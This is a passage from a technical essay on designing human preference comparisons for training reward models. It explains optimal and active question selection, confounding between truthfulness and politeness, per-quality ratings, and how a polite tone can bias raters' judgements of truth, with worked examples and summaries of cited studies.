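The calculation above used the weights that the comparisons are meant to estimate. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues, 2024) avoids this circularity by replacing the part that depends on the weights with a constant lower bound, so that only the difference vectors matter. For the business plan, this criterion would choose 50 pairs of (1, 1) and 50 of (1, −1). With the real weights, that design has a determinant of 89, about a tenth lower than the best design chosen with knowledge of the weights.

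Before any rater starts, Mukherjee and colleagues' method, Dope, calculates how often to ask each question. It then draws questions at those rates. It also covers questions in which a rater ranks several answers. They proved that the rates that give the largest determinant also minimise a bound on the worst prediction error for any question. The method needs at most d(d + 1)/2 different questions for d features, so at most three for two features and 435 for 29.

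They also show why drawing questions at random can be wasteful. If only one question in 2,000 carries information about some feature, random drawing picks it once in 2,000 comparisons on average, whereas an optimal design includes it often. Opposed pairs are also informative but rare in a dataset of mostly polite truths and rude falsehoods, so random drawing would seldom pick them.

In tests on 2,000 questions from HH-RLHF, Dope needed 300 comparisons to rank the answers as well as the closest competing methods did with 1,000. On the Nectar dataset, with five answers to each question, it needed 150 rankings where the closest competitor needed 500. The raters were simulated and followed the assumed choice model exactly, so the savings with real people could be smaller. The features came from text embeddings, so the experiments don't show how well the method recovers weights on named qualities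 such as truthfulness.

### Picking the next question from what is still uncertain

A developer can choose each question based on the answers so far, which is called active learning. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues did this for simulated driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). Their method keeps a probability distribution over the possible reward weights and updates it after each choice. It then generates the pair of trajectories expected to rule out the most remaining possibilities, a criterion called volume removal. The method converged on the right reward faster than non-active approaches.

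But *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that, under volume removal, a question with two identical options is optimal. In practice, the search usually stops at some other question, but often a nearly pointless one, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

Their alternative is information gain, which subtracts one kind of uncertainty from another:

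information gain = uncertainty about the choice now − average uncertainty if the weights were known

A good question is therefore one where the developer can't predict the choice but each possible rater would choose confidently. Suppose the developer believes the weights are equally likely to be (4, 1) or (1, 4).

| Pair | First answer wins if weights are (4, 1) | If weights are (1, 4) | Information gain |
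|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical answers | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Polite truth and rude falsehood | 99% | 99% | 0 bits |
| Polite truth and polite falsehood | 98% | 73% | 0.11 bits |
| Blunt truth and polite falsehood | 95% | 5% | 0.72 bits |

Before asking a rater to choose between two identical answers, or between a blunt truth and a polite falsehood, the developer would give each option even odds of being chosen. Volume removal uses only that forecast, so it rates the two questions equally. Information gain rates the second question higher, because a rater with either set of weights would find that choice easy.

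Bıyık and colleagues tested both criteria in simulation and with people, using 15 participants for two simulated tasks and 12 for a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions chosen by each method. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and in both simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour learned from them. Bıyık and colleagues also allow each question to have a cost, and prove that the robot should stop asking when the best remaining question's cost exceeds the value of its information. One of their costs favours pairs that differ mainly in one feature, because people may find them easier to interpret. For truthfulness and politeness, this cost would make opposed pairs less likely to be chosen.

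*MORAL* (Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2022) comes closer to estimating an exchange rate. Its method first learns a separate reward from each expert's demonstrations, then uses comparisons only to learn how much each reward should count. In one simulated world, an agent could deliver packages, help people or clean tiles, and a simulated user wanted these in a certain ratio, such as 3 to 1 to 1. After 25 questions, most of the learned behaviours came close to the desired ratio. More questions helped when the method chose them by volume removal, but 50 randomly chosen questions did worse than 25. Even when 30% of the answers were random, questions chosen by volume removal did slightly better than randomly chosen questions answered without errors.

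In a simpler world, where an agent had to rescue six people and then fight a fire, MORAL asked 25 questions, and its agent saved 5.8 people on average and spent 40 time steps on the fire. Christiano and colleagues' method, which learns a single reward from comparisons alone, used 1,000 questions, and its agent saved 5.6 people and spent 12 time steps on the fire. MORAL had an advantage because it also had demonstrations and a ready-made reward for firefighting. Still, the results suggest that a developer can use much less data by scoring the qualities separately and using comparisons only to learn the weights.

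### When the available pairs are confounded

Active selection can only choose from the available pairs. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tested it in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, using recorded behaviour with misleading correlations built in. In three of their six tasks, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and stops there, still water predicts success, so a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere.

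They also proposed their own method, IMPEC, which uses information gain to pick a recording and then collects comparisons until it has found that recording's place in a ranking of all the earlier ones. The ranking then implies the results of many comparisons that nobody had to make. The table gives the average true reward of the trained agents over five runs.

| Task | Ordinary selection | Information gain | Volume removal | IMPEC |
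|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 18.1 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.2 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 11.8 |
| Lava | 8.7 | 13.3 | 9.8 | 17.7 |
| Lava, goal moves | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Fetch a key | 10.6 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 11.5 |
| Go to a door | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Plain information gain and volume removal were often statistically indistinguishable from ordinary selection. IMPEC did better on most tasks, though Chen and colleagues say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. The averages depend mostly on how many of the five runs ended with a reward model that had learned the wrong goal.

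If truthfulness and politeness are fully confounded in the data, even a full ranking of the answers could not show how much people value each one, because the comparisons it implies lie on the same line as the ones raters made. The developer would need to add new answers to the pool.

### Selecting comparisons for language models

Shen and colleagues, who gave the formula for Fisher information in Bradley–Terry models, also applied D-optimal design to reward models for text. They treated the features in the reward model's last layer as the qualities and used the current model to estimate P for each candidate pair. After each batch of judgements, they retrained the model and selected new pairs. They compared eight selection rules on HH-RLHF, using answers from three language models and replacing human raters with existing reward models. Two versions of D-optimal design gave the best and most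 stable results. Batches of 125 comparisons worked better than batches of 1,000, presumably because the estimates of P were more up to date.

The purpose of estimating the weights is to train a better chatbot, and errors in some weights matter more for this than errors in others. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) derive a criterion that accounts for this difference in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their criterion adds up the uncertainty in every direction, weighted by how much that direction affects what the chatbot writes. They prove that, up to constants, this sum determines both how well DPO does and how well any method could do with the same comparisons.

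Han and colleagues recommend generating many answers to each prompt, which is cheap, and paying raters to compare only the most informative pairs. They note that if the answers are near-duplicates, some things can't be learned from any number of comparisons. In simulations, selecting answers in proportion to how likely the model was to write them did poorly, and barely improved with more data. This is a problem for a developer who relies on a chatbot's typical answers, because few of them are blunt truths. Han and colleagues also trained a small chatbot on half of the 160,800 comparisons in HH-RLHF. As judged by GPT-4.1, it did better when their criterion selected the half than when the half was chosen arbitrarily.

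Other goals call for asking about different pairs. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) want to predict the winner of every pair, so they stop asking about a pair once its winner is clear, even if the size of the score gap is still very uncertain. This would suit a developer who only needs to know whether the exchange rate is above 1, which opposed pairs would settle.

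*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the opposite advice. Its two new selection rules favour pairs with a large predicted gap in quality, because earlier work found that such pairs are good for training chatbots. With answers from 30 language models and another model as the judge, the resulting datasets matched or beat standard ones with as few as a sixth of the judgements. The two recommendations are compatible. A chatbot can learn a lot about good answers from pairs in which one answer is much better. But for a rater with weights (2, 1), the largest gap is between a polite truth and a rude falsehood, so a dataset of such pairs could reveal very little about the exchange rate.

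### When the trained chatbot supplies the next pairs

Many developers collect comparisons in rounds. They train a chatbot on the first batch, have it write new answers, ask raters to compare those, and train again. Later rounds can include pairs that the first batch lacked, even though no one designed them.

Suppose the first batch compares only polite truths with rude falsehoods, so the developer learns that the two weights add up to 3, but an accident of training determines how that total is split between them. Suppose also that the chatbot initially wrote all four kinds of answer equally often, and that the penalty for changing its behaviour has strength β = 0.5.

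| Learned weights | What the chatbot then writes | What a random new pair shows |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | Truths, half of them polite | A difference in politeness only, half the time |
| (0, 3) | Polite answers, half of them true | A difference in truthfulness only, half the time |
| (1.5, 1.5) | Polite truths, 91% of the time | Two answers of the same kind, 83% of the time |

With weights of (0, 3), the reward model gives truthfulness no weight, and the mistake shows up in the next round. Raters now compare polite truths with polite falsehoods and pick the truth 88% of the time, so the truthfulness weight must be 2. Since the weights add up to 3, the politeness weight must be 1. The weights (1.5, 1.5) are also wrong, but they lead the chatbot to write mostly polite truths. Only about one new pair in 250 would be an opposed pair, so the error takes longer to find.

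New rounds can therefore leave the original line, but only in directions the current reward model pushes the chatbot. The chatbot writes more of any kind of answer the reward model overrates, which lets raters object, but it stops writing the kinds the model underrates, so raters never see them. A real chatbot also doesn't start out writing all four kinds equally often, so blunt truths might hardly appear in any round. Peschl and colleagues warn that drawing questions from the current agent's behaviour can get the process stuck at a local optimum, and suggest using a separate policy to explore. A chatbot developer could reserve part of each round's budget for rewritten answers that the current chatbot would be unlikely to produce.

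Choosing which of the chatbot's own answers to compare may not help much. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, trained chatbots with up to 7 billion parameters by repeated DPO, with other models as judges. An active method for choosing pairs had no consistent advantage over random selection, and each round took about 20 times as long. Its clearest benefit was with Gemma-2B, the weakest starting model, where it prevented the severe damage to general abilities seen in some runs with random pairs. They tested only one active method, which favours pairs with a large predicted gap, so the result doesn't count against choosing opposed pairs. They also didn't try to measure the weights people place on different qualities. Still, the results suggest that a developer who only wants a better chatbot may not need a special method for choosing pairs.

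### What can go wrong with a design

**Provisional weights** may be wrong. Suppose a developer assumes weights of (2, 1) and buys 50 politeness pairs and 50 opposed pairs, but the real weights are (1, 2). The determinant is then 52 instead of 97. One-quality pairs also give 52, so in this case the developer loses the advantage over the simpler design but does no worse. A developer can limit the risk by starting with a small batch chosen without guessing the weights, then using the results to design the next one.

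**Unlisted qualities** are harder to deal with, because a design separates only the qualities someone has scored. Designs based on embeddings don't need a list, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that theirs depends on informative embeddings. Embeddings may not capture truthfulness.

The choice model can also be wrong, and the most efficient designs are bad at revealing it. These designs use only two kinds of pair, which give two equations for two weights. Such equations always have a solution, so the developer can't tell whether a weighted sum describes the raters. Splitting the 100 comparisons about equally between truthfulness pairs, politeness pairs and opposed pairs lowers the determinant from 97 to 89. That loss of efficiency seems well worth it, because the developer can then test the weighted sum against the opposed pairs.

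**Difficult questions** may make raters less reliable. Weighing a blunt truth against a polite falsehood may take more effort than noticing that one of two true answers is kinder, but the Bradley–Terry model treats the two pairs as equally hard if both have a gap of 1. Suppose the first kind of pair doubles the rater's temperature τ. The rater then picks the blunt truth 62% of the time instead of 73%, and a developer who doesn't know about the extra noise would estimate an exchange rate of 1.5 instead of 2.

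Even a developer who knew exactly how noisy the raters were would lose information. The determinant for politeness pairs and opposed pairs would fall from 97 to 29, well below the 52 for one-quality pairs. The advantage of opposed pairs disappears once raters' answers to them are about one and a half times as noisy as their answers to other pairs. Choosing questions by information gain doesn't automatically avoid this problem, because it relies on a model of which questions people find hard, and Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method is only as good as that model. The developer can measure the extra noise by showing some raters the same pairs twice and checking how much more often they change their answers on opposed pairs than on one-quality pairs with similar odds.

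## Asking raters about each quality separately

The comparisons most useful for estimating the exchange rate may also be the hardest to judge. A developer can make the task easier by asking narrower questions, such as "Which answer is more truthful?" and "Which is more polite?", or by asking raters to explain their choices.

### Measuring a quality is not weighing it

Suppose raters compare a blunt truth with a polite falsehood. Asked which answer is more truthful, 95% pick the truth, and asked which is more polite, 99% pick the falsehood. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gaps are 2.9 for truthfulness and 4.6 for politeness. These gaps measure only how easily raters can tell the answers apart on each quality. A rater who doesn't care about politeness can still see which answer is ruder, so the ratio of the gaps, 0.64, is not an exchange rate between truthfulness and politeness.

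Rating each quality separately doesn't make it possible to separate the weights on truthfulness and politeness when the comparisons are confounded, either. If every overall choice is between a polite truth and a rude falsehood, the choices determine only the sum of the two weights, however accurate the separate scores are.

The scores give the difference vector, so the overall choices are needed only to estimate the weights. For a rater with weights (2, 1), 200 choices between true answers that differ in politeness and 200 choices between blunt truths and polite falsehoods would place the exchange rate between about 1.6 and 2.4. A developer who doesn't collect such choices has to set the exchange rate another way, by adopting a rule or picking a number.

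### One comparison per quality

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, collected the two sets of comparisons behind HH-RLHF. For the helpfulness set (about 118,000 comparisons), crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and picked the more helpful of two replies. For the harmlessness set (about 44,000), they tried to provoke the chatbot and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

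Reward models trained mainly on one quality did much worse than chance on the other, so the better answer on one quality must often have been the worse answer on the other. Models trained on both sets learned to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Larger models were less sensitive to the proportions of the two kinds of data. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later project that used the same process, researchers trained their initial models on helpfulness comparisons alone, which is easy when the data are separate.

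However, nobody in this scheme had to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Suppose a developer also asks about truthfulness and politeness separately, then pools 1,000 comparisons of blunt truths with polite falsehoods. Raters judged which answer was more truthful in 800 of them and which was more polite in the other 200. If they answer either question correctly 88% of the time, the blunt truth wins 73% of the pooled comparisons. Raters with weights (2, 1) would produce the same figure, but here it only reflects how the developer divided the comparisons between the two questions. With 500 comparisons of each kind, truthfulness and politeness would appear to count equally.

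If raters judge truthfulness only on factual questions and politeness only in personal conversations, a reward model may also learn to associate each quality with a type of prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this problem with HH-RLHF.

Asking about one quality at a time separates only the qualities that the developer asks about. Bai and colleagues treated honesty as part of helpfulness, telling workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. They didn't expect workers to check many facts, and workers often preferred answers with broken web links. The reward models' most confident mistakes on a separate test were also failures of honesty. In the worst one, a user asked how US presidential elections work, and the model scored a thorough explanation with subtle errors much higher than a reply that admitted not knowing.

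In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) had raters judge both qualities on the same pairs of answers. Raters first marked each answer as safe or unsafe after considering 14 categories of harm, then ranked the answers independently for helpfulness and harmlessness. Developers can then identify pairs in which the more helpful answer is less harmless. For example, if a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed reply is more helpful but less harmless than a refusal.

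Raters agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgements and 66.5% of safety judgements, but only 61.7% of single overall choices. In quality checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements and fewer than 80% of the overall ones. The narrower questions were evidently clearer, but some of the disagreement about overall choices may have come from raters who agreed about each quality but weighted the qualities differently. A developer who stops asking for overall choices therefore gets cleaner data but loses evidence of how much raters value each quality.

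### Setting the balance by a rule

Dai and colleagues didn't try to learn the balance from raters. They trained one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score below a limit. In effect, the chatbot maximises

helpfulness score − λ × harm score

where λ rises when average harm is above the limit and falls when it is below. So λ is an exchange rate, but it depends on the limit and on how harmful the chatbot currently is, and it changes during training.

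A limit needs a fixed zero, which Bradley–Terry scores lack. Dai and colleagues set this zero using the safe and unsafe labels. They trained the harm model to give unsafe answers positive scores and safe answers negative ones, as if each answer were being compared with an imaginary one on the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Over three rounds of training, the share of harmful answers on the test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%, and human evaluators also found the answers more helpful. Among seven fixed values of λ from 0.01 to 100, the very low and very high ones improved one quality but worsened the other, and values of 1 and 2 still did worse than an adjustable λ.

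A developer who thinks of truthfulness as a constraint could set a similar limit on falsehood and leave politeness to the raters. But *Safe RLHF* limits only the average harm, so many extremely safe answers can offset a few very harmful ones. A limit on average falsehood would likewise permit an occasional serious lie.

*Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2020) develops a more general theory of such rules. It starts with an example of two self-driving cars, one comfortable and one fast. When people compare the two overall, 60% prefer the comfortable car, but a majority prefers a third car, which switches between the two styles, to either of them. You couldn't predict this from overall comparisons of the first two cars. Separate judgements of each quality suggest an explanation, because the first two cars each do badly on one quality and the third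 does acceptably on both.

With a single criterion, the usual solution is the von Neumann winner, a mixture of options that wins at least half the time against any other option. With several criteria, a mixture that does this on every criterion may not exist. The developer therefore specifies a target set of acceptable combinations of win rates. One target set might require at least 40% on both comfort and speed, while another might require at least 30% on each and a total of at least 90%. The Blackwell winner is the mixture whose win rates come closest to the target set against its toughest opponent.

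Every weighted sum of the criteria corresponds to some target set, but some target sets produce winners that no weighted sum would. The number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of options but only in proportion to the number of criteria.

The target set, rather than an exchange rate, now determines how truthfulness trades off against politeness. Suppose a chatbot can give only the blunt truth or the polite falsehood, and raters judge each quality as before, with 95% recognising the truth and 99% recognising the politer answer. Suppose the distance from the target is the larger of the shortfalls in truthfulness and politeness.

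| Target for truthfulness | Target for politeness | How often the Blackwell winner gives the blunt truth |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 69% |
| 30% | 50% | 27% |

The raters' judgements are the same in both rows. If the chatbot could also give a polite truth, that answer would meet both targets on its own, because no other answer beats it on either quality. The mixtures are also less appealing here than in driving, because a passenger experiences both driving styles, while a user who receives the polite falsehood gains nothing from someone else being told the truth.

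Bhatia and colleagues tested the idea with five simulated driving styles. Fifty people compared every pair on five criteria, such as predictability and collision risk, and also overall. One style won the overall comparisons and all nine weighted sums that the researchers tried. They had chosen two target sets before collecting the data, and 41 new people judged the resulting mixtures. 66% of them preferred one mixture to the overall winner, but only 29% preferred the other. Separate judgements can therefore lead to a better or worse result than overall choices, depending on the target, which Bhatia and colleagues leave to the designer.

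### Scores trained together with overall choices

Raters can also score each answer on each quality instead of comparing two answers. Such scores are scarcer than overall choices because good ones are expensive to collect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore train one model on both in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*. A shared language model turns each answer into an embedding. They train one output to compute an overall score from the embedding, using the choices and the Bradley–Terry rule. They train a second output to predict the score for each quality by minimising the squared error. The choices and the scores can come from different prompts and answers.

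The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, using 40,000 overall comparisons and the quality scores from HelpSteer2.

| Base model | Output | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Overall score | 68.5% | 77.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Average of quality scores | 66.0% | 79.9% |
| Gemma 2B | Overall score | 64.2% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2B | Average of quality scores | 55.8% | 65.4% |

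Each output benefited from the other's data. But RewardBench tests whether a model picks the better answer overall, so the gains don't show that the correctness score became a better measure of correctness. Joint training could even make the score a worse measure by pulling it towards whatever people like overall.

Zhang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a high overall score guarantees a minimum average of the quality scores. This guarantee is of little use to a developer worried about truthfulness, because a blunt truth and a polite falsehood can have the same average. The proof also assumes that the quality scores, taken together, tend to rise with overall preference.

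Another condition is that the pairs vary in every direction of the embedding space, which they don't if their difference vectors all lie along a single line. If truthfulness and politeness each correspond to a different direction in that space, this condition rules out full confounding, but the variation that separates them can still be tiny. If the embedding doesn't encode truthfulness, the condition can hold even when truthfulness and politeness always change together.

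Zhang and colleagues argue that the condition normally holds as long as the data don't all lie in a lower-dimensional plane. But they also say that embeddings usually have more dimensions than the data's intrinsic rank. Taken literally, this would mean that the data do lie in such a plane.

In this work, one version averages the quality scores, so the developer has decided to count a point of verbosity as much as a point of correctness. Another version follows ArmoRM and trains a second network to set the weights. That network learns from overall choices, so it would face the original problem if those choices were confounded.

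### Asking for reasons

Raters can also say which differences mattered to them. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* with a mushroom-picking task. Each mushroom has six features, including colour, smell and weight, and its tastiness is a weighted sum of them. Besides asking which of two mushrooms was better, the researchers asked which had the better colour, smell and so on, and which features mattered to the decision.

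Their method treats every feature the rater leaves out as irrelevant to that choice. Suppose a rater prefers a heavy green mushroom to a light brown one and mentions only colour. The method adds a new comparison with the weights swapped, so a light green mushroom beats a heavy brown one. If the mushrooms differ in all six features and the rater mentions one, swapping the other five in every combination gives 31 new comparisons.

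In simulations, this approach learned an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than overall choices alone, and its advantage was largest when only one feature in six mattered. It also did better on a flight-booking task in which GPT-4 identified the relevant features from descriptions people had written, such as a wish for few stops.

Applied to chatbot answers, the swap would turn a confounded pair into an opposed one. If a rater prefers a polite truth to a rude falsehood "because it's true", the method adds a comparison in which a rude truth beats a polite falsehood. The original choices could not have included that comparison, and the rater may not agree with it. Suppose raters give truthfulness a weight of 2 and politeness a weight of 1, but mention only truthfulness because it matters most to them. The added pairs then have the same 95% win rate as the original ones, so the fitted weights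 are 3 for truthfulness and 0 for politeness, even though the raters do value politeness. Peng and colleagues reduce this problem by assuming only that a feature was irrelevant to the choice at hand, and they note that swapping features may be difficult in text.

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use longer explanations to train reward models that write a critique before choosing an answer. Such models can pick the right answer for a bad reason. In one example, a reward model compared two answers about the French Revolution, called both factually correct and chose the one with the better structure. The human rater chose the same answer, but because the other one contained historical errors. The critique was flawed in 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices and 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. On mathematics problems, models rarely reached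 the right answer by invalid reasoning, because the answer is hard to guess.

Wang and colleagues discourage lucky guesses by giving the reward model extra credit when it makes the right choice and its main arguments match those in a human critique. Human critiques are expensive, so they also train another model to predict this credit for comparisons that lack one. They report an average accuracy of 64.8% on seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% without the extra credit. But the seven scores they list average 63.4%, so the gain is closer to two percentage points than three. The trained reward model's critiques also used words such as "incorrect" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

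When the better answer was also better organised, a critique like the one about the French Revolution can show that accuracy decided the choice, but not how much worse organised that answer would have had to be for the rater to choose the other one.

### Showing raters what the model has inferred

Instead of asking raters to explain themselves from scratch, a developer can show them what a model has concluded from their choices and let them correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, developed a method for this. It starts by finding a short list of dimensions on which the options in some domain differ:

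1. The method samples pairs of options, some similar and some very different.
2. A language model writes reasons for choosing each option.
3. It groups the reasons into 10 or 15 dimensions, each with a name and a description of its two ends. For films, one is emotional depth, which runs from "emotionally neutral" to "highly emotional".
4. It judges which option in a pair is higher on each dimension, and a Bradley–Terry model turns these judgements into scores.
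5. A ridge regression finds the direction in the embedding space that best predicts each dimension's scores.

The researchers then fit a person's choices with one weight per dimension, instead of one for each of the embedding's 4,096 numbers. After each choice, the person sees statements about the three dimensions on which the options differed most, such as "You prioritize moral integrity". People keep or remove each statement in one version of the task, and in the other they can adjust it on a five-level scale, which for films runs from "prefer to skip" to "love".

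The person's edits enter the fit through a second penalty, alongside ridge, that pulls the weights towards the values the edits imply. Suppose the choices fix only w_t + w_p = 3, leaving the edits to determine how that total is split. If the edits imply weights of (1.5, 0.3), a small penalty centred on those values gives (2.1, 0.9), whereas one centred on zero gives (1.5, 1.5).

Wojtowicz and colleagues ran two preregistered experiments, in which 450 people chose between actions in moral dilemmas and 449 chose between films. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers tested how well a model predicted each choice after being fitted to the others. For people who only made choices, the researchers compared the named dimensions with the same number of random directions. For the rest, they compared fits with and without the edits.

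| What the researchers added | Change in accuracy, moral dilemmas | Change in accuracy, films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Keeping or removing statements | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Changing statements on five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

All the gains were statistically significant, and the small loss was not. The edits had modest effects relative to the variation between people, with standardised sizes of 0.39 and 0.17 for dilemmas and 0.24 for the five-level edits to films. Edits helped most after only a few choices, and the fits with and without them converged as choices accumulated. They would not converge for weights that the choices can't identify. The named dimensions also predicted choices at least as well as the same number of principal components, so using dimensions that people can read didn't reduce accuracy.

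People preferred summaries of their tastes that took their edits into account, even when the edits didn't improve predictions. On a six-point scale, they preferred these summaries by an average of 0.47 to 0.64 points for dilemmas and 1.07 to 1.37 for films. The 1.07 comes from people who kept or removed statements about films, the only group whose edits didn't improve predictions. A rater's approval of a list of inferred values therefore doesn't prove that the list is accurate.

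The numbers assigned to the rating words also need care. In the experiments, the researchers set the values of the five levels for each dimension according to how widely the options differed on it. If truthfulness varies twice as much as politeness in the pool of answers, a person who says "like" for both would be recorded as giving truthfulness twice the weight. The same dependence on scale and variation made the ridge penalty's exchange rate arbitrary.

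The researchers also applied the method to language-model answers, without raters. Its 15 dimensions captured about 6% of the variation in embedding differences, compared with 15% to 17% in the other domains. The best possible 15 directions would have captured about 43%. Much of the variation may come from differences in topic that have nothing to do with quality, because the calculation pairs answers at random from the whole collection. The 6% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of people's choices the dimensions would explain.

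The dimensions also overlapped more for language-model answers than in the other domains. The researchers measured independence by the reciprocal of the variance inflation factor. It averaged 0.54 for language-model answers and was between 0.84 and 0.90 in the other domains.

For truthfulness and politeness, the list of dimensions is a bigger concern than either figure because it includes neither quality. It does include conciseness, clarity, emotional resonance, formality and sustainability. Raters who could edit only these statements couldn't say that they chose an answer because it was true. A developer would have to add the missing dimensions by hand, and would still need someone to check the facts.

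### Effort and self-knowledge

Extra questions take time, but how much they burden raters depends on the questions. Peng and colleagues assigned people to three groups of 12 and had each group answer 30 questions about mushrooms. People who also had to judge every feature took longer than those who made only overall choices, and found it harder to describe their preferences. People who judged every feature and also described the important ones were not significantly slower or more frustrated than those who made only overall choices. That is odd because they had the most to do, and groups of 12 are too small to rule out a real burden.

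The experiments with films and moral dilemmas were also short, with median sessions of about 10 and 14 minutes. None of this shows how a rater's judgement changes after hours of answering several questions about every pair. A developer can reduce the load by having fact-checkers score truthfulness, other people score tone, and a third group make the overall choices. This may also keep the scores more distinct. HelpSteer2's raters scored correctness and helpfulness separately, but the two scores still nearly coincided. A rater who scores both truthfulness and tone may also let a pleasant tone raise the truthfulness score.

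It is harder to tell whether people know their own reasons. The mushroom study doesn't test this, because the researchers gave participants the formula for tastiness and asked them to apply it. The gains from edits in *From Weights to Words* are better evidence that people have some insight, since those participants were making their own choices. Movva and colleagues also found that raters' explanations often matched the features that distinguished the answers, which suggests the same. But people in the film experiment endorsed statements that didn't help predict their choices.

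Asking people to state their weights directly may be the least reliable approach. In the driving study, Bhatia and colleagues asked participants how important each of the five criteria was. The average weights were nearly equal, between 0.18 and 0.22. People may have cared equally about all five, or averaging may have hidden large differences between participants. The results don't show which, because the same driving style won under every set of weights.

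Answers to a question such as "How important is truthfulness to you?" also have no units, so two people can give the same answer and mean different things. A developer could instead ask about a specific trade-off, such as "Would you accept being told that your meal boxes will break even, when they will lose £2 each, in return for a kinder reply?" A rater who answers that question is choosing between the two replies in an opposed pair.

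## When tone colours the judgement of truth

A rater can tell that a meal box sold for £10 loses money if it costs £12 to make, so an opposed pair about the meal boxes measures how the rater weighs truthfulness against politeness. Few raters can check a claim about drug interactions or tax law as easily. Some will judge whether the claim is true by how the answer sounds, and then even perfectly designed pairs give the wrong weights.

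### How a misperception enters the weights

Suppose a rater sees an answer's truthfulness as

perceived t = t + k·p

where k is how much one unit of politeness adds to perceived truthfulness. The rater can only weigh what they perceive, so the score behind their choices is

r = w_t·(t + k·p) + w_p·p = w_t·t + (w_p + k·w_t)·p

A developer who fits the choices to real truthfulness and politeness will therefore estimate the weight on politeness as w_p + k·w_t. The first term is how much the rater likes politeness for its own sake, and the second comes from the rater mistaking politeness for truth. Here are the results for a rater with weights (2, 1).

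| k | Fitted weight on politeness | Fitted exchange rate | Blunt truth beats polite falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.5 | 4 | 82% |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.67 | 27% |

This derivation doesn't depend on which pairs the rater saw, so using better pairs or more of them doesn't help. The usual check doesn't detect the problem either. With k = 0.25, one-quality pairs give weights of (2, 1.5), which correctly predict that the blunt truth wins 62% of opposed pairs. A rater who cared only about truthfulness would appear to have an exchange rate of 1/k, or 4.

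The fitted weights predict what raters will choose, but not what they would choose if they knew which answer was true. A developer needs to know the latter to train a truthful chatbot.

Relying on tone can be quite reasonable. If most of the polite answers a rater has read were also true, politeness is evidence of truth. Let ρ be the correlation between the two qualities in the rater's past experience, with both on scales that vary equally, and let a run from 0, for a rater who can't check a claim at all, to 1, for one who can check it perfectly. If everything follows a normal distribution, the rater's best guess is on average

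perceived t = a·t + (1 − a)·ρ·p

With ρ = 0.6 and a = 0.5, this is 0.5t + 0.3p, and weights of (2, 1) become (1, 1.6). The rater still expects the correlation, even if the developer has removed it from the pairs.

### Confident answers and missed errors

An early experiment on this problem varied assertiveness instead of politeness. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", or cautiously and uncertainly. Other instructions asked for technical language or for words a child would understand. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of the answers, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves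 for each type of error, because the instructions might have changed how many errors the models really made.

Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. They marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious ones. Complexity had no comparable effect. Crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in complex answers as in simple ones, while the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

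Crowdworkers also saw some answers that the same model had written for a different prompt. They marked these as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A poor overall impression apparently made them expect errors, which is a reason to doubt separate scores for each quality.

In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered overall quality scores much less than refusals did. Under the formula above, this could mean either that people care little about factual errors or that they care but fail to notice them.

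The study has two limitations here. First, the researchers set the standard for what counted as an error, knowing what they were testing, and they acknowledge that it isn't strictly unbiased. Second, the study concerns assertiveness, which is not the same as politeness. "It's Canberra, as any child knows" is rude and assertive, while a tactful correction often hedges. If hedging makes a polite answer sound less reliable, k is negative, as in the first row of the table, and the developer will underestimate how much people value politeness.

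### Agreeing with the user

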